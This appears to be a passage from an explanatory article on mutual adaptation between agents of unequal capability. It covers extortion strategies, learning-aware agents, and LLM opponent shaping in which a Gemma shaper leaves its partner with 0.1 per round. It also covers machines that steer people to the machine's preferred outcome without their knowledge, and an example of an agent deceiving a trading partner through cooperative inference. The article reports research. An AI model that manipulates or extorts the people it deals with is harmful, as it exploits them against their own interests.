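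If her refusal persuades the chain to deal fairly, each will get 3 a month. That is 1.09 more than she got by giving in, so five months of fair dealing would make up for six months of refusal. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, which is bargaining with a single offer.

The roaster's threat to refuse works only if the chain is paying attention and can change course. Press and Dyson advise an extortioner whose partner simply adapts to leave the strategy running unattended. If the roaster refuses while nobody at the chain is watching, she loses 0.91 a month and gains nothing. The chain is then in its strongest position, like Schelling's bargainer who can't receive messages. Refusal is more likely to work against an extortioner that keeps learning. *Outlearning extortioners* describes "unbending" strategies that can push such an extortioner towards fairness.

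In a published exchange, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that two extortioners with fixed strategies gain nothing from each other. If each insists on gaining three times as much as the other, the only possible gain for both is zero. In the same exchange, Press suggested a better use for related strategies, which let each player set the other's average score anywhere from 1 to 3, whatever the other does. Two players who know this can agree to give each other 3, and punish any breach by lowering the offender's score for a while. Neither can gain by breaking the agreement, because neither controls its own score.

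### Agents that learn to shape other learners

Press and Dyson derived extortion by algebra. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that AI agents can discover it by trial and error. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect (cheat). If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1.

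The experiments used two kinds of agent. A "naive" agent updates its strategy after every batch of games and judges each move only by what happened later in the same game. A "learning-aware" agent remembers a whole series of games and updates only after the series ends. Its training therefore rewards moves that lead the naive agent to play differently in later games, even if those moves lower its own reward in the current game.

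The learning-aware agents learned to extort the naive ones, even when they started by always defecting. When two trained extortioners then learned against each other, both became cooperative. This is probably because an extortioner still rewards cooperation, though stingily, so while both keep learning, each can raise its payoff by cooperating a little more, and both demand less as cooperation rises. Sigmund and Nowak's extortioners stayed at zero because neither could change its strategy.

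Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other when they trained with both naive agents and each other, but got stuck in mutual defection when the researchers removed the naive agents. The remaining agents all updated at the same slow pace, so none could watch another learn during a series or find out that its behaviour could change another's. Cooperation also failed when the researchers used an older training method that gave too much weight to the current game, and when they ignored that a naive agent learns from many parallel games at once.

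Meulemans and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain a puzzling result with LOLA, a 2018 method in which each agent calculates how its own behaviour will affect its opponent's upcoming learning steps. Two LOLA agents that look a few steps ahead learn to cooperate, but when they look many steps ahead, each tries to extort the other and both do badly. Looking further ahead makes each agent treat its opponent as a naive learner it can influence, when the opponent is also trying to extort it.

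Being shaped can leave the naive side better off. In another of the experiments, two agents picked apples, which grew faster when somebody spent time cleaning a nearby river. Either agent could also "zap" the other, freezing it for a while. Learning-aware agents got naive ones to do more than their share of the cleaning and to zap less. The naive agents did most of the adapting and fared worse than the learning-aware ones, but they earned more than they did against agents trained by older methods, because there were more apples and less fighting.

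### Adapting within a single game

Meulemans and colleagues had to build two kinds of agent that learned at different speeds, but Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation with only one kind in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents were small neural networks that played 100-round games with the same payoffs and could base each move on all earlier rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents that looked only at the last round and cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they had. After training, the learning agents cooperated with each other.

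Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when the researchers either told the agents at the start who their opponent was or removed the simple opponents. Each change took away the agents' reason to identify their opponent during a game and adjust to it.

Weis and colleagues then went through the process step by step. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to identify an unfamiliar one within a game and settle on the best response. They froze this agent, so that it could still adjust during a game but no longer improved from one game to the next, and trained a new agent against it, which learned to extort it. When two such extortioners trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, both within each game and over the course of training.

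However, with one training method, the extortioner averaged about 0.9 a round, less than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation. It took the larger share of a smaller total. With a more standard method, it averaged about 1.25, but pairs of extortioners trained this way were unstable, and some of them fell back into defection after starting to cooperate.

These agents are far simpler than a modern language model, but language models also adjust to what happens earlier in a conversation. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested shaping on two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One copy updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games. When both copies learned in the ordinary way, they ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, with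 an average payoff of 1 each. With a shaper, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the other copy 0.1.

This is worse than extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, because an extorted partner still does better than it would by refusing. The ordinary learner could have secured a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting, so a no-regret rule would have prevented nearly all of its loss. The shaper also won at matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which a no-regret learner would have been safe. The training methods commonly used for language models evidently don't provide a no-regret guarantee, at least in runs as short as these.

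### When only one side can shape

In these experiments, agents moved from extortion to cooperation when both sides could influence what the other learned. Parties of very unequal capability are more likely to resemble the frozen agent and its extortioner. The frozen agent adapted its moves well but couldn't change how it chose them, and its opponent profited from that adaptation. Similarly, the roaster may revise her terms every month without asking whether the chain has learned to predict the revisions.

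Cooperation among capable agents is little evidence of how they will treat a weaker one. The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues cooperated with each other but extorted naive agents, and they inferred which kind they were facing from behaviour alone. Testing such agents only against each other would therefore miss the extortion. The cooperation itself depended on training against naive agents, without which the learning-aware agents learned only to defect.

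A shaper can also use its influence to help the learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shapers guided ordinary learners towards better joint results in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can play safe by catching a hare. Cooperation was in the shaper's own interest in that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same method gave the shaper 3.96 and the learner 0.1. The difference came from the payoffs, which the weaker side did not control.

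The weaker side can choose how it learns, but the choice is hard if it doesn't know whom it is facing. With Press and Dyson's payoffs, a no-regret rule guarantees it an average of about 1 and keeps that average from falling to 0.1. But the same rule gives up the 1.91 it could get by submitting to an extortioner and the 3 it could get from a partner willing to be fair.

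## Laboratory games between people and adaptive machines

The learners in those experiments were programs. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) used people as the learners and varied how the machine adapted to them. The game stayed the same, but the outcome and who benefited from it depended on the machine's method.

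### A bar on a screen

Each participant saw a bar on a web page, with the instruction to keep it as small as possible. Moving a mouse or finger from left to right set a number h between −1 and 1. The machine set a second number, m, which the participant never saw. The bar's height showed the participant's cost, which depended on both numbers:

person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

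The machine had a cost of its own:

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

These goals neither matched nor directly conflicted. Chasnov and colleagues computed where play should end under different assumptions about how each side reasons. The costs in the table come from the two formulas, and lower is better.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's ideal | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
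| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts the other's reactions | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's ideal | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The three experiments each had 20 participants from an online recruitment platform. They received $2 for 10 to 14 minutes, no matter how small they kept the bar, so the "costs" were not monetary.

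### Fast and slow machines

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, repeatedly taking a step in whatever direction lowered its own cost. For any given h, the machine's cost is lowest when m equals h, so each step moved m a fraction α of the way towards h. Chasnov and colleagues tested seven values of α from 0 to 1. At 1, the machine copied the person's position at once. At 0.003, with 60 steps a second, it took almost four seconds to close half the gap. At 0, m stayed at −0.2.

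People settled near −0.2 with the slowest machines and near 0.2 with the fastest, so making the machine faster moved play from the Nash equilibrium to the outcome in which the person leads. By the formulas, this shift reduces the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080 and leaves the machine's at 0.020.

The result at a rate of 0 is less informative than it looks, because the researchers had fixed the machine at its Nash number and the person only had to find the best reply to it. At a rate of 0.003, the machine could move away from that number, and play still gathered around the Nash equilibrium.

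This is probably because people judge a move by what happens soon afterwards. Suppose someone at −0.2 tries moving to 0.2. Her cost jumps from 0.144 to 0.224 before the machine reacts, then falls to 0.080 as the machine follows her. At a rate of 0.003, her cost takes 3.7 seconds to drop below its starting value, so if she tries the new position for only a second, she will think it is worse and go back. At a rate of 0.3, the same drop takes about a thirtieth of a second, and she notices only the improvement. She can therefore lead the machine without knowing that anything is following her.

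Speed would not have mattered if people had also used gradient descent, considering only how their cost changed with h while m was held fixed. Chasnov and colleagues point out that changing the speeds of two such players doesn't change where they settle.

Two people playing each other differ less in reaction speed than a person and a machine do. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs play games of movement and effort, and most pairs ended at Nash equilibria. People who played both sides, using one hand for each, found cooperative solutions instead.

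In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the speed experiment with games in which one or both sides controlled two numbers. Each version had 30 participants. Faster machines again moved play towards the outcome in which the person leads.

They then gave a new group more information by replacing the single shape that grew and shrank with a grid of dots around the cursor. Lighter dots marked positions where the participant's cost would be lower if the machine stayed where it was. This moved play back towards the Nash equilibrium, and people's costs no longer fell steadily as the machine sped up. Because the dots did not account for the machine's response, those shown near the equilibrium pointed people back to it, even when the machine would soon have followed them to a position with a lower cost.

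Part of this effect may come from the machine's update speed. The researchers sampled the first display 60 times a second and the second only 24 times. If the machine updated once per sample, as their algorithm indicates, it was also 2.5 times slower in the second group, which would itself push play towards the Nash equilibrium.

### When the machine models the person

In Chasnov and colleagues' second experiment, the machine followed a policy, a rule that gives a value of m for every value of h, starting with m = h. The machine tested each policy in two 20-second trials, adding a small constant to m in the second, and measured how far the person moved in response. It then switched to the policy that would be best if the person kept reacting in the same way. It did this ten times.

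The formulas show why this went badly for the machine. Under the policy m = h, a person who plays optimally moves 0.2 to the left for each unit that m moves to the right. To lower h, the machine sets m slightly higher for each h, so its next policy is m = 1.17h. But the new policy changes the person's best move. She wants m to be near 0.7, and each step she takes to the right now moves m further toward that value. So she moves right, to 0.24, although the machine had predicted that she would move left.

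The machine then measures her reaction again, raises the slope to 1.26, and repeats the process until the slope reaches 1.35. At that point each side correctly predicts the other's reactions, which game theorists call a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The person's cost has fallen from 0.080 to 0.060, and the machine's has more than doubled. The machine measured her reactions accurately at every stage but wrongly treated them as fixed, when they depended on its own policy.

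Participants moved in the predicted direction, but the reported test statistics imply that they covered only about two thirds of the predicted distance on average. The final policies on both sides did not differ significantly from the prediction.

The person's gain also depended on this particular pair of cost functions. Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiments with costs of a different mathematical form, and play again shifted towards the predicted equilibria. The costs below come from putting those equilibria into the new formulas. Lower costs are better, so −0.87 is better than −0.60.

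| Outcome with the other cost functions | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.85 | −0.87 |
| Person leads | −0.87 | −0.72 |
| Each side correctly predicts the other's reactions | −0.60 | −0.61 |

In this game, speed barely helps the person and leaves the machine much worse off. When each predicts the other accurately, both do worse than when the person leads. So a machine that models people will not necessarily lose to them, and people will not necessarily gain from being modelled.

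### When the machine tests its own policies

The machine in the third experiment used a simpler method. It again started with m = h, then tried two slightly different slopes in consecutive trials, compared its own costs, and changed the slope in the direction that lowered them. It never estimated what the person wanted or how she would react.

In theory, this process ends at a slope of 5/11, or about 0.45. If we substitute m = 5h/11 into the person's formula, it becomes

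person's cost = 0.096 + 0.397h²

which is lowest at h = 0, exactly where the machine wants her. Starting from there, a small move to the left would lower her cost at a rate of 2/15 per unit if m stood still. But the move also drags m to the left, and that raises her cost at a rate of 22/75 × 5/11, which is also 2/15. The two effects cancel, so she has no reason to move either way.

She is making no mistake, because no other position would give her a smaller bar under that policy. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* (Chasnov, 2024) describes the participants as unknowingly serving the machine's goal to the detriment of their own.

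By the end, participants had moved nearly four fifths of the way from 0.2 to 0. Neither their final positions nor the machine's final cost differed significantly from the machine's ideal, though both tests came close to significance (P = 0.07). The slope was still significantly above 5/11. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that play reached the ideal. The sample may also have been smaller than reported, because the ratio of test statistics to effect sizes in the preprint's table for this experiment fits about 10 people better than the stated 20.

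The evidence is stronger for the direction in which play moved than for exactly where it ended. Chasnov and colleagues repeated this experiment with a machine that at first did not react, with nine different targets for the machine, and with the other cost functions. Play moved to the machine's target each time.

Whether the machine harmed these people depends on the comparison. The person's score of 0.096 (lower is better) is worse than the 0.080 she gets by leading a fast machine, but better than the 0.144 she gets at the Nash equilibrium with a slow one. In this game, she therefore does better with a machine that steers her entirely to its own ideal than with one that slowly follows its own short-term interest.

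### Why the slow machine did not lead

The slow machine got 0.020, the same as the fast one, although the earlier results on slow adaptation might suggest that it should have become the leader and done well. Staying nearly still gave the person time to respond to it, but leading well also requires choosing the right place to stay.

For a fixed m, the person's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15. If the machine took this into account and committed to m = −0.08, she would move to −0.16. The machine's cost would drop to 0.016, and hers from 0.144 to 0.108. But a machine that uses gradient descent will not stay at −0.08, because once she is at −0.16, it can lower its cost by moving towards her. She responds by moving further left, and they end up at −0.2, where both are worse off than if the machine had stayed at −0.08.

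In Zrnic and colleagues' model, the slow spam filter can lead because its owner compares rules by how well they work after the spammers have responded. The slow machine in the bar game instead evaluated its cost only at the person's current position.

The best fixed number leaves the machine with a cost of 0.016, while the best policy reduces it to 0. A policy can do better because it also determines what happens if the person changes her action, so it can make every alternative less attractive to her than the one that is best for the machine. The hotel chain, for example, could do more by setting a price for each delivery day than by offering one fixed price, because the right prices would make Tuesday the roaster's most profitable day and she would choose it herself.

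Speed still mattered in the third experiment, but the machine led through its policy, which changed more slowly than its actions. The machine adjusted its number with every movement of the mouse but kept its policy fixed for a whole trial. That gave the person time to find her best response, and the machine then evaluated the policy by the result.

The method works because people adapt. If a participant had found 0.2 in the first trial and returned to it in every later one, whatever the bar did, the machine would have done best with a slope of about 1, and her cost would have stayed near 0.080.

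Stubbornness would hurt her more if she started late. With the slope already at 5/11, going back to 0.2 would raise her cost from 0.096 to 0.112. At the step size the researchers used, the machine would need about eight more updates before her cost fell below 0.096 again, and the experiment had only ten in total. She would also have to know that the machine was learning between trials, which the screen didn't show her.

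Chasnov and colleagues note that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about policies too, but that the machine could then move up another level, and so on indefinitely. They saw no such contest in their data. Their participants had a few minutes, no training and no bonus for thinking harder, so we can't infer from the experiments how well an experienced negotiator would resist.

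### Using the same method for the person

A machine can also find out what a person wants by changing its own policy. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) presents a way to do this for devices such as an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps someone walk. The exoskeleton should minimise the wearer's effort but may be unable to measure it.

Their algorithm receives only the person's actions as input. Suppose her cost function is h²/2 + m²/2, so she wants both numbers to be 0, and the machine's first guess for m is 0.6. In one trial, the machine stays at 0.6 and she moves to h = 0. The machine records 0 as its guess for her preferred position.

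In the other trial, the machine moves with her, so that m = 0.6 + h. She can now lower m by giving up some comfort. Her best choice is h = −0.3, which brings m down to 0.3 and halves her cost from 0.18 to 0.09. The machine takes 0.3 as its new guess. The next round brings the guess to 0.15, and after ten rounds it is below 0.001. The guesses stop changing only at her ideal, where she has no reason to push the machine in either direction.

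Isa and colleagues had 80 people play a game with a machine in which each side chose one number. The machine started with one of eight wrong guesses about the person's ideal, with ten people assigned to each guess, and its estimates quickly approached the ideal from all eight. The result was the same for another 60 people, 20 in each of three versions where one or both sides chose two numbers.

In both this experiment and the one that steered people to the machine's ideal, the machine varied its policy and observed the result. The machine that steered people kept the changes that lowered its own cost function, while the machine in this experiment changed its policy in the direction the person pushed it. A participant would have trouble telling the two apart, because in both experiments she saw a shape and had to keep it small.

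The test was easy in some respects. The researchers chose the cost function themselves, and in it the best h doesn't depend on m, so the machine could find the person's preferred position in one trial. People who failed five attempts at a similar task could not continue, so the results describe attentive people who could already do what the algorithm assumes. Isa and colleagues report that pilot experiments with the earlier, more complicated cost functions also worked, but they give no data.

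*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026) describes a robot that helped 20 people with wrist movements while estimating each person's cost function from those movements. For a typical participant, the estimates settled in about 20 seconds. Physical assistance is a more realistic setting because people felt real effort and did not rely on a bar to judge how they were doing. But a robot built to assist gains nothing by steering people away from what they want, so the experiment is closer to the exoskeleton case than to a bargain.

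### People who know they are training an AI

Participants in the bar games had no reason to think that their choices would affect the machine's later behaviour. People who know that their choices will affect a machine's behaviour may change those choices to influence it. *Deep mechanism design* (2025) raises this as a problem for AI systems that learn social and economic rules from human behaviour, since participants may try to sway the resulting rules.

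Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested for such behaviour in *The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making*. In five experiments, people played the ultimatum game, deciding whether to accept splits of money proposed by other participants or by an AI. If they refused, both sides got nothing. The researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI to make proposals.

Those participants turned down more unfair offers to teach the AI to make fair ones. Refusing $2 in a game over $10 costs a player $2, but the refusal would more than pay for itself if it raised just one later offer from $2 to $5. But people also changed their play when they would not benefit from the training themselves, so they were not simply trying to get better offers later.

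This is good evidence that people try to teach the AI, but not that the teaching works. For the AI to become fairer, its learning method would have to learn what people were trying to teach, and its owner would have to want that. If the owner instead trained it to keep as much money as possible, refusals could still raise its offers, because a refused offer earns the proposer nothing. But the AI would have no reason to offer more than the least people would accept.

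Training the AI also affected how people played afterward. Treiman and colleagues invited people back to play again and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI before kept playing as they had during the training, although each refusal still cost them money.

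## When the stronger party adapts to the weaker one

People who refused unfair offers in order to teach an AI fairness couldn't know what it would learn from their refusals. A lesson works better if the teacher chooses it with the learner's likely interpretation in mind, and better still if the learner knows the teacher is doing so. Researchers call this cooperative inference. In this kind of co-adaptation, the party who knows more has a good reason to adjust to the one who knows less.

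### Choosing examples for the learner

Suppose the hotel chain's agent knows which coffees the guests at a new hotel like, and it tells the roaster by sending her one coffee they enjoyed. She thinks it equally likely that the guests like both light and dark roasts (A) or only dark roasts (B). A light sample would prove A, but a dark one is consistent with both.

If the agent picks at random from the coffees the guests like, it sends a dark sample half the time under A and always under B. When she receives one, she should therefore put the chance of B at 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3.

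The agent can do better by predicting her reasoning. When A is true, a light sample would make her certain of A, while a dark one would leave her only one-third confident in it. Suppose the agent chooses samples in proportion to how strongly each would make her believe the truth. It then sends a light sample three times out of four when A is true. If she knows this, a dark sample becomes stronger evidence for B, and she can put the chance of B at 1/(1 + 1/4), or 4/5.

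*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) analyses what happens when both sides keep repeating these steps. Each step normalises a set of probabilities, meaning it rescales them to add up to 1.

| Round | Chance that the agent sends dark under A | Her belief in B after a dark sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 10 | 1/20 | 20/21 |

In the limit, light always means A and dark always means B, although the two never agreed on a code.

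Yang and colleagues measure success by the average probability that the learner gives to the truth. By that measure, we can compare what each side's adaptation contributes:

| | She takes the sample at face value | She allows for how the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks at random** | 62.5% | 67% |
| **Agent picks the most informative sample** | 75% | 100% |

The agent's adaptation alone adds 12.5 percentage points, and hers alone adds about 4. Together they add 37.5.

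Cooperation can't always achieve this. Yang and colleagues proved that, when there are as many examples as possibilities, communication becomes perfect only if there is exactly one way to match each possibility with its own fitting example. Here only the dark sample fits B, which leaves the light one for A. If both samples fitted both possibilities equally well, the roaster would stay at 50% however long the two reasoned about each other, and they would need to agree in advance which sample stands for which possibility.

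Many models of how people talk, how children learn and how robots signal their intentions use this kind of reasoning. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) shows that these models differ mainly in how many steps of reasoning each side takes. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends the method to lessons with many examples.

### When the weaker party is the teacher

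A person dealing with an AI assistant often knows what they want when the assistant doesn't. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this situation as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from their behaviour. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teaching, learning and communication in this game as all serving a shared objective.

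In this game, a person's ordinary behaviour may not be the best way to teach an assistant. Suppose a hotel manager likes both light and dark roasts, and an assistant is watching to learn which coffee to buy. Without the assistant, the manager might order either. When the assistant is watching, light is the better order, because ordering dark would suggest that the manager likes only dark. Teaching this way takes more effort than just doing the job, so the person has to weigh that extra effort against the later benefit.

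The exoskeleton algorithm in the previous section required less of people, who revealed what they wanted just by doing what was comfortable.

### Strong chess engines with weak partners

A strong chess player may have to play worse to be a good partner to a weaker one. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this with teams that each paired a strong engine with a weak one. The standard strong engine was Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero that plays better than any person. The weak one was Maia, which imitates human players. Most of the tests used Maia's weakest version, which plays like someone at about the 20th percentile on the website Lichess.

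The teams played in two formats. In "tag team", a coin flip before each move decided which partner would play it, and the partners could not consult. In "hand and brain", the strong engine named a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chose the move. People also play hand and brain, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often makes worse choices that suit his partner better.

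Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of engine to work with Maia. The table gives the results of the tag-team versions in ordinary chess against Leela. The win share counts a draw as half a win.

| Engine | How it allows for Maia | Win share against Leela alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Searches ahead using only Maia's own judgement of moves and positions | 0.5% |
| Expector | Simulates the next two moves for every way the coin could fall, then uses a strong engine to judge the results | 14% |
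| Attuned | Starts as Leela and trains further on games between mixed teams | 12.5% |

All three lost heavily to Leela in solo play but beat it in both team formats, where each side had the same version of Maia. The expector scored highest in tag team, at 66.5%, and the tree engine scored highest in hand and brain, at about 60%. Weakness alone doesn't explain these wins, since Maia scored only 40% when it played without a strong partner against Leela's hand-and-brain team.

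To find out where the advantage came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered a team's chance of winning. In tag team, the expector's moves lowered it by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's partner lowered it by only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. So the expector played worse than Leela by 0.21 points a move, but its partner played better than Leela's partner by 0.84.

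The expector got this result partly by choosing positions in which its partner, Maia, was less likely to go wrong. This reduced the partner's loss on its next turn by 1.88 points when Leela moved in between, and by 0.61 when the opposing Maia did. The expector also set traps for the opposing Maia, which raised that player's loss by 1.38 points when it had the next move.

In hand and brain, the tree engine relied even more on the opponents' mistakes. The pieces it chose made its partner's moves slightly worse but also led the other team into larger errors.

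These engines depended on having a good model of the weak player. Hamade and colleagues paired expectors that used a general version of Maia with 23 programs, each imitating a particular person's play. The median win share fell to 53.3%, although the expectors still won significantly more than half the points with 18 of the 23. Engines designed for Maia failed when paired with a weakened version of Stockfish, a different chess program, that was about as strong as Maia. Knowing a partner's strength was not enough, because equally strong partners make different mistakes. All the weak players were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well such an engine would work with a person.

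### Robots that work out who will give way

A person may be less predictable than Maia, and may also adapt to the machine. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) studied a robot that estimates how willing its partner is to adapt.

In the main task, a person and a robot carry a table through a door. The robot prefers to face the door because its sensor then has a clear view of the way, while the person prefers the robot to face away from it. If they turn the table in different directions, it doesn't move.

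The robot uses a bounded-memory model, which assumes that people base their choices on only the last few steps. It also uses α, the chance that a person will switch to the robot's plan, from the first section. Because α is unknown, the robot starts by treating the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely and updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule.

The robot initially estimates a 50% chance that the person will switch. Each refusal makes high values of α less likely, so the estimate drops to 25% after one refusal, 17% after two and 12% after three, ignoring the model's small allowance for random actions. If the person switches at the first opportunity, the estimate rises to 75%. The robot keeps pushing for its own plan until a switch no longer seems likely enough to be worth the delay, then gives way.

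The length of the assumed memory matters. In a pilot study with a memory of one step, 23% of the sessions went wrong when the robot and the person gave way at the same time. The person then went back to their original plan, and the robot wrongly inferred that they were willing to adapt. Nikolaidis and colleagues used a memory of three steps in the main experiment.

In that experiment, 69 participants worked online with a simulated robot. With the robot that estimated α, 57% changed to its plan, compared with 26% for a robot that had learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them. People also rated the robot that estimated α as more trustworthy than one that never gave way, though they weren't significantly more satisfied with it.

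### Why stubbornness works

When a person and a robot have to move a table together, a stubborn person gets their way because the robot can't move it alone. Once the robot estimates that the person almost certainly won't switch, insisting on its own plan only delays the job. The person has in effect committed, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

The joystick-controlled arm from the first section is different because it can reach either bottle whatever the person does. A robot rewarded only for the task would ignore the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore changed its reward so that it got 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, but lost 0.32 points for each step in which it and the person were heading for different bottles.

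Suppose the robot is six steps from the better bottle and the person wants the other one. If the person never switches, the robot loses 6 × 0.32 = 1.92 points by insisting and gains only 1, so it should give way. If the person has a 50% chance of switching after each step, the expected loss is only 0.63 and the robot should insist. With three steps left, the robot should insist even if the person never switches, because it would lose only 0.96. This matches some simulations in which the robot had almost reached the better bottle by the time it discovered that the person was stubborn, and kept going.

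In the experiment with real people, the robot that always went to the better bottle performed best, but people trusted it less than the robot that estimated their willingness to adapt. They did not trust the estimating robot significantly less than one that simply did what they wanted.

Comments from another experiment suggest that some people learned to be stubborn because the robot gave way to them. The 58 participants carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Of those who had held out over the table, 79% held out again, while half of those who had adapted to the robot adapted again. Earlier behaviour was only a weak predictor, explaining about 12% of the variation.

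When 43 other people repeated the table task, those who had insisted on their own plan trusted the robot more after it went along with them. Even so, only 13% of them switched to the robot's plan in the second part. Trust made people more likely to adapt at the start, but succeeding with their own plan also made them more confident in that plan.

More recent robots can ask people what they mean. Nwankwo, Ellensohn and colleagues (2025), in *SIL*, describe one that keeps numerical summaries of its own understanding of the task and its estimate of the person's. When the two differ too much, the robot stops and offers possible interpretations. It completed 90.4% of its tasks.

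Nwankwo and colleagues present this as adaptation in both directions. Compared with a complete success, however, a failure reduces to zero the part of their formula that moves the robot's understanding towards the person's, and doubles the part that moves its estimate of the person towards its own understanding. They reason that people rephrase an instruction that didn't work. That may be a good prediction, but it leaves the weaker party to do more of the adapting after a failure. The robot also measures agreement by comparing its own understanding with its estimate of the person's, so the two could match while the person is still confused.

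### Teachers that learn how to teach

AI developers often use a strong language model to train a weaker one. The weaker model usually learns to imitate the stronger one's answers, or to match the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. In both cases, only the weaker model adapts. Several projects from 2026 make the stronger model adapt as well.

In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to help a smaller model with mathematics problems. They gave each simulated student a hidden preference for one kind of help, such as explaining the mistake in its last attempt or breaking the problem into smaller goals. If the teacher offered the wrong kind of help or revealed the final answer, its message didn't reach the student model, and the teacher got a short complaint instead. The teacher's reward was how much the student improved.

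On its own, the student got 36% of the problems right. It got 48.6% after lessons from an untrained teacher and 69.0% after lessons from a teacher trained on students with varied preferences. When Xu and colleagues trained a teacher only on students without preferences, the student got 52.0%. Most of the improvement from training the teacher therefore came from practice with students who needed different kinds of help. Training on varied preferences also improved the teacher's results with three types of student not included in its training, whose average score rose from 47.9% to 65.1%.

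The test measured a narrow kind of success, though. The student model never changed, and it answered the same problem it had just discussed, with the accepted parts of the lesson still available. A student who could solve that problem might still fail a similar one a week later. Human teachers preferred the trained teacher's teaching to the untrained one's in 79.6% of comparisons, but that doesn't show that people learned more from it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* notes that simulated partners can't replace evidence from people about learning, trust or autonomy.

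In *Residual Advantage*, Chen and Pang (2026) trained both a student model and its teacher. The student attempted mathematics problems, an automatic checker marked the answers, and the teacher indicated which steps deserved more or less credit. Guidance from a fixed teacher raised the student's average accuracy by 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points over training with the checker alone. Updating the teacher on the student's attempts, to make it familiar with solutions it would not have written itself, added another 1.0 to 1.5 points.

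A teacher can also adapt without making the student more like itself. In *SocraticPO* (2026), the teacher finds the mistake in a failed attempt and gives brief advice, but the student writes its own next answer and is rewarded only for doing the task well.

### When the stronger party has other goals

The stronger party adapts helpfully in all these cases because its objective includes the weaker party's success. In some cases, it needs the weaker party's help. The robot needs its partner to carry the table, and the strong chess engine relies on its partner when the coin flip gives that partner the move. In others, such as the bottle task and Sherpa, the designers wrote the weaker party's success into the reward.

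Either reason can fail. A robot that learned to carry the table alone would no longer need to wait for a stubborn partner. A designer can remove a reward for agreement or set it too low, and the reward protects the person's wishes only when it exceeds what the robot would gain by ignoring them. If the better bottle were worth 15 points instead of 11 and everything else stayed the same, then with six steps left the robot would still lose at most 1.92 points by insisting but would now gain 5, so it would ignore even someone who would never switch.

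The stronger party may adapt just as closely to the weaker one when their goals conflict. In the tag-team games, the two weak players were copies of the same program, and the expector used its predictions of that program to help one copy and trap the other. The teacher in *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) also uses its student's record, but it gets a higher reward when the student does worse. If it could choose freely, it would do best by setting tasks the student could never do, but it can still provide useful practice if its designers choose suitable tasks.

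Reasoning that helps someone learn from a cooperative teacher can also make them easier to deceive. Suppose the hotel guests like both roasts, but the agent wants to buy light roast elsewhere and would rather the roaster didn't offer it. The agent sends the roaster a dark sample, which the guests did enjoy. If she takes it at face value, she sees a 50% chance that they like only dark, which is false. If she assumes the agent chose at random, she raises that to 67%. If she assumes the agent was trying to inform her and follows the reasoning to its limit, she becomes certain of it.

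In most dealings with the roaster, the agent's interests would partly match hers. Both gain if her coffee suits the guests, so the agent has reason to learn how she works and explain what it needs in a way she can use. But their interests conflict on price, and the agent can also use what it learns to predict the lowest price she will accept.

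## Who changes whom in everyday use of language models

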